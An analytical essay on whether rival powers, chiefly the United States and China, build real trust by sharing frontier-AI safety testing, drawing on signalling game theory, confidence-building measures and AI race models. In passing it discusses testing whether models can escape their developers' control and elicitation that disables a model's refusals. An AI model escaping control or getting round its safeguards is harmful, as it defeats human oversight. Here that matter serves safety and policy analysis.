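# Whether shared AI safety testing builds trust between rival powers or only signals it

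## What rivals would share, and what it would mean to build trust

Shared AI safety testing is any arrangement in which rivals exchange testing methods, test results, or access to AI models for testing. The rivals are mainly the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and the models are frontier models, those at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, even as they continued to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

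Supporters of shared AI safety testing hope it will give rival governments reason to trust each other. Sceptics see a gesture that requires little sacrifice, and that a government planning to exploit its rival could make as easily as an honest one. Who is right depends largely on what the governments would share.

### What a safety test measures

A safety test, or evaluation, measures whether a model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves as its developer intended, or whether its safeguards hold under attack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) names the main techniques. Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems, scored the same way for every model. In red-teaming, people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. In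 agent evaluations, the model gets tools and works through a long task by itself.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could break into a company's network. They build a similar, isolated network, plant weaknesses in it, and give the model a command line and a goal, such as copying a file from a protected server. They run the test many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the tenth attempt. They record how often it gets the file and, when it fails, whether it still found the vulnerable machine, stole a password, or reached the server.

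Careful testers also try to bring out the most the model can do by giving it better instructions or more time, or by disabling its refusals. Without this step, called elicitation, a low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly. A separate test then restores the safeguards and measures whether an attacker can get around them.

### Methods, results and access

Sharing testing methods can reveal almost nothing or a great deal. Written protocols mostly codify what both sides already know. A government can disclose even less and still help its rival somewhat. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) suggests naming the officials who must approve a worrisome capability, or just defining which capabilities need the extra approval. General-purpose testing software, such as the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect, also reveals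 little.

The contents of a serious cyber or biological test are harder to share. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating what an AI attack could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which no government wants to give a rival. Elicitation techniques, which testers use to measure a model's best performance, are sensitive because they can also improve the model. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since written that instruction into their models' standing prompts. A precise measure of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a target to work toward.

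Test results show how capable a model is and perhaps where its safeguards fail, but the recipient has to take the sender's word for them. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's limits and its red-teaming results, have the same weakness. A developer can publish one without giving anyone access to the model, which protects its research but stops outsiders from checking the claims. Shoker and colleagues add that the cards often describe the model before its final safety training, while the public gets only the later version, so an outsider who repeats the test is testing a different version. The problem is worse between hostile states, since either may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its model's abilities.

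Access lets the rival run the test itself, but it also exposes the most. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint exercises may require privileged access to the model and the systems that test it, and that a hostile partner could compromise either. In the network example, visiting testers would learn what the model can do, how the host measures it, and possibly something about how the host secures its computers. Even then, the host might present a weaker model than the one it uses.

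That last possibility is a problem of verification, which means checking a rival's claim without relying on its word. Verification tests a claim somebody has already made, such as that a model learned from a particular dataset, whereas evaluation uncovers something unknown, such as what data the model learned from. Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification research and shared protocols are less risky areas for rivals than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. They ranked these areas by the dangers of sharing and did not set out to compare the benefits, so the ranking does not show how much trust each kind of exchange could produce.

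### Confidence-building measures

Shared testing is a kind of confidence-building measure, an agreed or unilateral step meant to reduce a rival's uncertainty about one's conduct or intentions, usually without limiting one's capabilities. These measures became popular during the Cold War, when a misread exercise or accident could have started a war. Shoker and colleagues give the examples of hotlines between capitals, foreign observers at military exercises, rules for rival navies that meet at sea, and exchanges of data on troop movements. Foreign observers, for instance, can see that an exercise is only an exercise, and the host army doesn't have to give up any tanks.

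"Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" came out of a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants from companies, government, universities and civil society settled on hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint red-teaming and crisis exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. The dataset proposal was fairly modest. Laboratories would pool examples of requests that a model should refuse, drawing on public but hard-to-find information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and test their models' refusals against a common standard.

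The workshop's case for cooperation depended on the claim that safety research is separate from performance research, so rivals can share the former without sharing the latter. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious. They cite training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour, as a safety technique that also improved performance. The workshop participants themselves could not say which incentives would persuade states to join, and they noted that shared data might not tempt the United States or China, which have plenty. No named author of the proceedings worked at a Chinese institution, but some participants stayed anonymous, so the list is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

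Having a channel also doesn't guarantee that a rival will use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report competing explanations for such refusals. Chinese commanders may regard transparency as a disadvantage, or officers may avoid reporting bad news to their superiors for fear of blame.

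### Osgood's strategy of small steps

Confidence-building measures usually come out of negotiation, which is hard for states that distrust each other. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start without it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a Harvard student group that each Cold War move drew a matching military reaction and hardened each side's image of the other as a villain. He found some hope in this pattern, because powers that copied each other's threats so promptly might copy conciliation too.

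His 1962 book set out the strategy as graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. It runs roughly as follows.

1. One state announces publicly, before it acts, that it intends to reduce tension and that the coming step is part of a deliberate policy.
2. It takes the step alone, without waiting for a bargain. The step should be peaceful in itself and give the other side a template to copy. One of Osgood's examples was to make the American early-warning system work in both directions, as a demonstration that Washington did not intend to strike first.
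3. It invites an answer and does not demand one. The sociologist Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay on strategies of this type, made this a condition of good faith: an initiative is genuine only if no demand for reciprocal action accompanies it.
4. It keeps its security. A psychology textbook from Macmillan stresses that the opening gestures leave the state's power to retaliate intact, and that the state answers hostility in kind.
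5. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger and carries more risk.

An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland magazine, quotes further rules from the book. The initiatives should range from science and culture to disarmament, and the opponent should not be able to predict where the next one will come before the state announces it. The initiatives should also continue for a considerable time whether or not the opponent responds. This last rule is hard to reconcile with answering hostility in kind, unless the state punishes the particular hostile act and continues the series.

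Bessent described a negotiated exchange, so it is not strictly GRIT. A GRIT version might begin with one government announcing the date on which it will publish its protocol for the network test. It would then publish the protocol without the attack techniques and invite the other government to do something similar. If the other government did, the first would share test results, and perhaps later allow some supervised access to a model.

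Osgood's rules also require sincerity. He thought that allies and enemies would soon notice an insincere initiative, and that it would achieve nothing. Whether they would notice insincerity that quickly in shared testing is disputed, because a rival may be able to fake the early steps for years.

### Trust, and two meanings of signalling

Trust here means one side's estimate of how likely the other is to prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the first side's restraint. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a formal model of reassurance on this idea. Trust in this sense differs from predictability. American officials might learn from shared tests that Chinese laboratories check carefully for biological risks. They might then worry less about accidents but believe as firmly as before that Beijing would race ahead if Washington slowed down.

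Evidence should move that estimate only so far as a trustworthy rival is more likely to have produced it than an untrustworthy one. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it works on odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Take an official who gives a rival a 30 per cent chance of being trustworthy, which is odds of 3 to 7. The rival shares a test protocol. If both kinds of government would be equally likely to do that, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. If a trustworthy government would be three times as likely to share, the odds become 9 to 7, or about 56 per cent. (The figures are invented; nobody has measured these probabilities for the United States or China.)

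Cheap talk is a message that a sender can send without giving anything up or committing to anything. A costly signal is an act whose sacrifice or risk makes it less attractive to an untrustworthy sender than to a trustworthy one. An extravagant summit does not qualify on expense alone, because it costs both kinds of government the same. GCSP's *Costly Signals* proposes examples for Russia and Ukraine, including an end to attacks on Black Sea ports and civilian nuclear plants. A belligerent that stops such attacks gives up a military option while it waits for the other side to respond, and that loss would matter more to one that meant to press its advantage.

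The word "signalling" has two nearly opposite uses. In everyday criticism, a government that is "only signalling" is putting on a display that gives nobody a justified reason to change their mind. In game theory, signalling includes acts that involve a sacrifice and so do give such a reason. A display may still persuade a hopeful official or a newspaper reader, which is one of the things its critics fear.

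### The dispute

The argument that shared testing builds trust starts from a common interest. Neither government gains if its own model helps a terrorist make a weapon or escapes its developer's control, so each has a reason to want the other's tests to work. Shoker and colleagues add that confidence-building measures can start small and grow into formal rules, which suits rivals who would never sign a treaty at the outset. On this view, a shared protocol may prove little by itself, but it leads naturally to requests for results, and then to requests to check them. A government with something to hide must at some point refuse, or cheat and risk discovery, so a series of exchanges can separate honest rivals from dishonest ones even if the first exchange cannot.

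Sceptics reply that the series will stop once it requires rivals to share anything sensitive. Rivals choose the safest subjects to share, for the sensible reasons that Bucknall and colleagues give, so a dishonest government can take part without giving up anything important. It may even benefit by seeing its rival's methods and gaining a reputation for responsibility. This objection is stronger when the commitment is looser. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

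An older disagreement about what drives rivalry underlies this. Osgood emphasised fear and distorted images, which reassurance can correct. Horowitz was sympathetic but objected that national interests, domestic politics and arms workers' livelihoods also sustained the Cold War. If fear mostly drives the AI race, better information about the other side should slow it, but governments that simply want the lead could understand each other perfectly and still race.

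Even if the tests are sound and the trust is real, critics also worry that shared AI tests might legitimise racing, by which they mean developing more capable AI faster, or with less caution, than a country would choose if it had no rival. Clinton St. Quarterly printed a similar charge, that the 1963 test ban ended up legitimising nuclear testing, since it let the powers go on exploding nuclear weapons underground. Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر* reports Bessent's statement after the November summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government can hold that position while exchanging testing practices, and critics fear that the exchange will make the position easier to defend.

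## When a shared test can tell a trustworthy rival from an untrustworthy one

A government that receives a rival's test protocol learns something about testing. It may also learn something about the rival, depending on which kinds of rival would have sent the protocol. Game theorists have studied this problem in general form. In the simplest version, the sender offers only words.

### What words alone can convey

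Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm that must offer a woman named Sally one of two jobs without knowing her ability. Suppose she would enjoy the demanding job only if her ability were high, and the easy job only if it were low. The firm can then believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would put her in a job she disliked. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, so the claim carries no information.

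Promises about future conduct have to pass two tests. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They call it self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to do what she said. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, a promise to cooperate fails both tests.

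The outlook is better in a stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and her partner, with the rabbits to herself, gets 8. A hunter who persuades her partner that she will hunt stag then has good reason to do it. But she would want her partner to hunt stag even if she planned to hunt rabbits herself, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. The economist Robert Aumann argued that her promise to hunt stag is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would help a good deal in practice. Two governments that would both prefer to slow down are roughly in the hunters' position, and each still has a reason to overstate its own restraint.

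How much talk can convey depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests overlap. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything when interests are fully shared, but talk in a zero-sum contest achieves no more than babbling. Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) found that between these extremes, an informed sender reports only a range within which the truth lies.

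Suppose a government has tested a new kind of model and scored its danger from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely beforehand. It reports the score to a rival and wants the rival to believe a number 10 points too high, so that the rival slows down a little more than the danger warrants. If the rival took exact scores at face value, the government would add 10 points. If the rival subtracted 10, the government would add 20, and the rival would soon learn nothing from exact scores.

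A vaguer report can still be credible. If the government says only whether its score is below or above 30, the rival will guess the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65. A government with a true score of 20 wants the rival to guess 30. An honest report leads to a guess 15 points below that target and a false one to a guess 35 points above it, so the government tells the truth. The more it wants to exaggerate, the less precise its honest reports can be, and once it wants to add 25 points or more, the rival can learn nothing from anything it says.

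Talk can even prevent an arms race if the players mostly want the same thing. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modelled two players who almost certainly both prefer that neither arms, but who would each arm if they expected the other to. Under some conditions, even a small probability that a player wants weapons regardless makes an arms race certain, because each player arms against a danger that probably doesn't exist. If that probability is small enough, talking beforehand can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. That condition is far from met when an official gives the other government only a 30 per cent chance of being trustworthy.

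Statements between adversaries can also be somewhat credible because of the reactions they provoke. In the crisis model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024), a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm, so diplomatic statements can change beliefs about intentions. The model deals with threats, though, and applies only indirectly to promises of restraint. Leaders also rarely speak to one audience at a time. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can either keep a speaker honest or make the message less credible. A government has the second problem if it promises restraint to a rival while promising its voters victory in the AI race.

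A recipient may be able to check test material, which it can't do with a promise. In its opening pages, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes: cheap talk, in which the sender can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A shared protocol is partly checkable. The recipient can run it on its own models to see whether it works, but it can't see whether the sender does the same, so the sender's claim to be running the protocol is still cheap talk.

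### Kydd's model of reassurance

When a trustworthy state can't convince a suspicious rival with words, it has to act. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) worked out which actions would convince the rival. His model has two types of state, and each state knows its own type but not the other's. A trustworthy state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival, an untrustworthy one prefers the reverse, and both prefer mutual racing to holding back while the other races.

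The following payoffs are illustrative. They are not estimates for any real government.

| Outcome for the state | Trustworthy state | Untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides restrain themselves | 4 | 3 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The untrustworthy state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The trustworthy state's best choice depends on its trust, *t*, the probability that the rival is trustworthy too. Suppose a trustworthy rival will hold back and an untrustworthy one will race. Then:

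- holding back is worth 4*t* + 0(1 − *t*) = 4*t*
- racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 + *t*

Holding back is at least as good as racing once trust, *t*, reaches 2/3, where 4*t* equals 2 + *t*. At a trust of 0.30, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing is worth 2.3, so two trustworthy governments that both start at 0.30 will race each other, although both would prefer that neither did.

A signal separates the two types only if the untrustworthy state would lose more by sending it than it would gain from the rival's trust, while the trustworthy state would lose less than it would gain. On these payoffs, both types gain the same amount from the rival's trust, which moves a state from mutual racing, worth 2, to its favourite outcome, worth 4. Sending the signal must therefore hurt the untrustworthy state more. If both types lost the same amount, the untrustworthy state would send the signal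 whenever the trustworthy state would.

Restraint is a greater sacrifice for an untrustworthy state than for a trustworthy one. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that in Kydd's model, both types lose equally if they hold back and the rival does not. But the untrustworthy state, which wants to exploit its rival, also gives up the chance to do so. Kydd therefore has the two states play twice, first for small stakes and then for large ones.

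Let the first round be worth a fraction *s* of the second, and let trust be 0.30 on both sides. Winning the rival's trust in the first round is worth 0.6 to either type, because it gains 2 in the second round if the rival is trustworthy. Compared with racing, holding back in the first round lowers the untrustworthy state's payoff by 1.7*s* and the trustworthy state's by 1.1*s*. If *s* is between about 0.35 and 0.55, 0.6 falls between these two losses, and only the trustworthy state will hold back.

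If the stakes are too small, an untrustworthy state can also hold back, to set up a larger betrayal later. If they are too large, a trustworthy state will not take the risk. Kydd finds that some suitable level of stakes always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. That is true for these payoffs, but at a trust of 0.10 the suitable range shrinks to between 0.105 and 0.118. Governments that cannot measure the stakes of a testing exchange would hit such a narrow range only by luck.

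Offensive realists, international relations scholars who expect states to assume the worst of each other, doubt that real diplomacy offers any such middle range. Yoder and Haynes think Kydd's mathematical model refutes this view if states are rational, though participants in their own laboratory experiment cooperated less than the model predicts.

The model also includes the outcome that sceptics of shared testing fear. If trust is already fairly high and the first-round stakes are low, both types hold back in the first round. The trustworthy state learns nothing from this but still holds back in the second round, when an untrustworthy rival exploits it. The misplaced trust existed before the exchange, which gave the untrustworthy state a convenient way to avoid disturbing it.

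Kydd tested his argument against the end of the Cold War. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) reports his finding that Soviet proposals in 1985 to stop nuclear testing and missile deployments barely changed American beliefs, while the withdrawal from Afghanistan, unilateral cuts in conventional forces and acceptance of revolutions in eastern Europe changed them a great deal. This fits the theory well, although these costly signals came later, when American officials had other reasons to reconsider.

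Walsh's own objection is that hawks and doves within a state start from different beliefs, and anyone who can block a policy may do so for reasons unrelated to the rival's sincerity. Washington responded generously to Mikhail Gorbachev's signals on political matters but offered little economic aid, because President Bush wanted smaller economic concessions than the Democrats in Congress did. So a testing exchange might convince every official in a government that a rival is sincere without changing that government's AI policy.

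### How far one exchange should move belief

Real governments are harder to tell apart by their actions than Kydd's two types. A trustworthy government may refuse an exchange that requires sacrifice because its intelligence agencies object, and an untrustworthy one may accept because it loses little by waiting. The likelihood ratio allows for this because it requires only that one type would accept more often than the other.

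Take the same official, who starts at a trust of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose 95 per cent of trustworthy rivals would take part in a cheap exchange, such as swapping written protocols, and so would 90 per cent of untrustworthy ones. For a costly exchange the figures are 80 and 20 per cent. (All of these are illustrative.)

- After one cheap exchange, the odds are 3/7 × 0.95/0.90 = 0.45, and trust is 0.31.
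- After one costly exchange, the odds are 3/7 × 0.80/0.20 = 1.71, and trust is 0.63.
- After a second, independent costly exchange, the odds are 1.71 × 0.80/0.20 = 6.86, and trust is 0.87.

Restraint is worthwhile once the official is two-thirds confident that the rival is trustworthy. One exchange that requires a sacrifice leaves the official just short of that level, and two raise confidence well above it. Exchanges that require little sacrifice could also reach it, but it would take 29 of them, and each would have to be independent of the others.

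An official learns much more from a low-stakes exchange when the rival refuses it than when the rival accepts, because nearly all rivals would accept. Only 5 per cent of trustworthy rivals would refuse the protocol swap, against 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so a refusal halves the odds that the rival is trustworthy and cuts trust to about 0.18. This is a decent argument for making the offer, but an acceptance is little reason to trust the rival more.

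The figure of 0.87 depends heavily on the two exchanges being independent, so that an untrustworthy government that went through with the first is still only 20 per cent likely to go through with the second. That is hard to believe, because the same leader may have approved both as parts of one plan, and a government that made the first exchange to win a rival's trust has a strong reason to make the second. If 80 per cent of untrustworthy governments and 90 per cent of trustworthy ones would continue after the first exchange, the second raises trust only from 0.63 to 0.66, which is still not enough.

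A second exchange adds more evidence about whether a rival is trustworthy if different people decide on it or if it puts a different advantage at risk. For example, a second round of biological testing protocols adds little to the first, while a delayed product launch comes closer to being a separate piece of evidence.

The receiving government can make this problem worse by rewarding every friendly step. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a highly reciprocal strategy gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate, so cooperation becomes a weaker sign of good intentions. A less reciprocal strategy makes cooperation a more credible sign but loses the benefits of cooperating with hostile states in the meantime. Osgood's strategy has this weakness because its growing concessions give an untrustworthy rival a reason to keep reciprocating.

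### Four ways to pay for a signal

Political scientists long recognised two kinds of cost that can make a signal credible. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found two more by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is a series of instalments. A public threat ties the sender's hands, because backing down later would be embarrassing. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because the government pays for them now but they reduce its losses if it fights a war.

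*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these four mechanisms to AI. The last column of the table extends the report's examples to exchanges between rivals.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI | A comparable testing exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Testbeds and other test facilities | A joint centre for testing models |
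| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips in data centres | Regular visits by the rival's testers |
| Reducible cost | At once, but keeping its word recovers some of the money | More interpretable models, work on common standards | Rebuilding domestic tests to a shared format |
| Hand-tying | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | A public pledge to withhold a model until the rival has tested it |

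These signals are all costly, but Kydd's condition is stricter. A joint test centre is expensive for trustworthy and untrustworthy governments alike, and both would probably want the equipment anyway. The two types may therefore be almost equally likely to build one, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1.

Regular visits are a better test of trustworthiness, provided the visitors can look where a government would hide a racing programme. A government with such a programme would have to move it, disguise it or risk discovery at every visit. But Quek points out that a state may stop carrying out a commitment that is spread over time, so a promise of ten years of visits deserves little credit until some of them have happened.

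Rebuilding domestic tests to a shared format is a modest example of a reducible cost. A government that expects to keep cooperating recovers the money through easier comparisons and less duplicated work, while one that plans to leave in a year expects to waste it. The sums are probably too small to deter a state that hopes to win an AI race, although Quek found that small reducible costs can matter. He asked 1,707 American adults to judge a country's threat to go to war over territory, and varied how much the threat had cost the country. High costs made the threat more believable under all four mechanisms, but low costs did so only when they were reducible. People may judge promises of restraint differently from threats.

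Hand-tying works only if somebody notices a broken promise and punishes it. Voters, allies or investors might do that if a government publicly pledged to hold back a model and then released it. They can do much less about a private understanding between the two sides.

The simplest exchanges impose almost none of these burdens. In the example of the isolated company network, publishing the protocol without the attack techniques takes a few weeks of work. Sharing a score takes little more, and the sender can choose which model to score. Supervised access to a model is a heavy burden, but mostly because visitors might steal something. That risk is about as serious for a trustworthy host as for an untrustworthy one, so accepting it isn't necessarily a good signal of trustworthiness.

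Delaying deployment comes closer to what Kydd's model requires. Suppose each government agreed to keep a new model out of use for three months while the other side tested it. A government that wanted mutual restraint would lose some revenue and convenience, while one that wanted to exploit a lead would lose three months of that lead. Most of what each side learned about the other's trustworthiness would therefore come from the delay rather than the tests. The delay would also have to cover internal use, since a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

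All of these signals are also harder to read because, as CSET notes, private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and their incentives may diverge from those of their home governments. If an American laboratory shares its tests with Chinese researchers, Beijing learns something about the laboratory, but it learns about Washington only if American officials had to approve the exchange or give something up for it.

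### Cooperation without trust

Some supporters of talks between the United States and China would say that this analysis sets the bar too high. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, has a section headed "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust." It argues that both governments need only understand how badly they could suffer if humans lost control of advanced AI. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an uncontrolled model that caused chaos across the country would threaten its rule. The report speculates that Beijing worries more about a rushed American model than about its own laboratories, which would give it a selfish reason to ask how Americans test.

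The think tank goes further on alignment and control research, which covers the methods developers use to make models behave as intended and to contain them if they do not. It suggests the United States might want to publish some of this research even if China published nothing in return. Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer, including models that anyone can download, and Americans would benefit.

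In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a format for talks based on the same idea. Experts from both countries would exchange testing protocols, red-teaming techniques and safeguards without trading concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government acts for its own reasons and tells the other what it has found. Their precedent is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In their view, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had already decided on the policy for itself.

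A government benefits from testing whether its own model can escape its own computers, whatever its rival does, so it should run the test even if it has no trust in that rival. No two-thirds threshold applies to this test. This is a good answer to the claim that rivals must trust each other before they can cooperate at all.

But a test that a state would run anyway reveals little about its intentions towards a rival. A government that wanted to race ahead and exploit every pause would still not want its models to escape, so it would run the test just as a trustworthy government would. Either government could easily describe the test to the other side. The likelihood ratio would therefore be close to 1, and the rival would learn almost nothing about which kind of government it faced. Parallel action is easy to agree on because it serves each state's own interests and is easy to report, but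 these same features make it weak evidence of goodwill.

MacCarthy and Schonander say that red lines and limits on releasing models could join the agenda only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. But each side would take the steps in their format for its own sake, so it's hard to see how those steps alone could restore that trust. They might make it easier to build later, because officials who already meet to compare protocols can propose a more demanding step more easily than officials who have never met. The Center for American Progress wants the talks to lead towards slower AI development, which leaves a similar gap. Self-interest may be enough to get both governments talking, but a government that slows down alone still risks the worst outcome in Kydd's model.

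Defenders of parallel action can reasonably reply that a routine test can still show competence and caution. Competence matters because restraint can fail by accident. Suppose an official puts the chance that a rival is trustworthy at 0.70, but thinks a trustworthy rival has only a 90 per cent chance of keeping its models under control. If an accidental breach would do as much harm as a deliberate one, the chance that the rival's restraint will hold is 0.63, below the two-thirds threshold. Good evidence of careful testing might raise the 90 per cent to 99. The chance would then be 0.69, enough to make restraint worthwhile, even though the official's view of the rival's intentions had not changed.

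Shared tests can also change the stakes by making governments more cautious. If the tests convince both governments that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous than they had thought, the value of mutual racing falls. If it falls from 2 to 1 in the illustrative payoffs, a trustworthy government needs a trust of only one half to hold back. Test results might instead show a government how close it is to winning, which could speed up the race. An untrustworthy government that saw the same results would also fear the race more, but its payoffs would still favor racing whatever its rival did.

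## What revealing test results does to a race

A rival can learn from an honest test result how capable the sender's model is, whatever the result also suggests about the sender's intentions. If two governments exchange results in good faith and find that their models are almost equally capable, each may trust the other slightly more. But each also learns that a small advantage could decide the race, and that it might gain that advantage by dropping a few precautions.

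### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

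A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, and the stronger team's capability is 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, then under the paper's formulas each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.8 and wins, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

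Now suppose both teams publish their capabilities, and the weaker team's is 1.3. The weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which would give it a score of 1.3. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety to about 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability is only 0.4, it can't win even with no precautions, so the stronger team can keep full safety and the risk falls to zero.

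In this example, publication reduces the risk when the gap is wider than 0.8 and increases it when the gap is narrower. Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

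According to the paper's abstract, danger increases as teams learn more about each other. The last column shows that this isn't always true, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper. Publication can be safer than secrecy when enmity is lower and cutting corners gains a team more. Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but a developer that tests its models is no longer completely ignorant. The model also leaves out the main benefit of testing, that developers can fix the problems they find.

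An exchange might also reduce enmity, and the paper recommends building trust between rivals for that reason. In the first column, publication raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. If the same exchange lowered enmity from 1 to about 0.76, the risk would return to 33 per cent. Enmity is how much a government minds losing, not how far it trusts its rival. But a government that expects a rival to use victory decently has less reason to fear losing.

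### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. Their measure of how little luck matters is decisiveness, *m*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two states' scores. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 86 per cent if *m* is 6, and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 20. When *m* is lower, the race is less decisive and a state gains less by cutting corners, so both states are usually more careful.

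In this model, when test results are secret, a weak state suspects that it is behind and takes risks with safety to catch up. When results are public, it may see that it can't catch up that way, but two close rivals may also see that they are close, which creates a different danger. In the main numerical example, with high enmity, publicity is safer when *m* is below 6 and secrecy is safer above 6. That threshold depends on the example's other settings, and nobody has measured *m* for AI.

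Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. On that view, governments should disclose capabilities early. But they may not take tests of dangerous abilities seriously until those abilities look close, and by then disclosure is riskier.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two dangers with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered the Soviets had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated a real but narrow lead, and Washington responded by speeding up its satellite programme. Neither case involved a deliberate exchange of honest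 results. The missile case depended on a bluff, so it supports disclosure that a rival can check.

A wide gap may not be reassuring if the rivals are hostile enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Similarly, *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a model where a laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the competitors are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. Test results that show a laggard how far behind it is could therefore lower the risk between commercial rivals but raise it between enemies.

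Revealed test results could also help the two sides reach a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Such a deal is easier to negotiate if both sides agree on who is ahead.

### When rivals can respond to what they see

In both of the main models, each side chooses its safety level once, so neither can see the other slow down and do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which two firms can change speed at any time, and reaches a more favourable conclusion about transparency.

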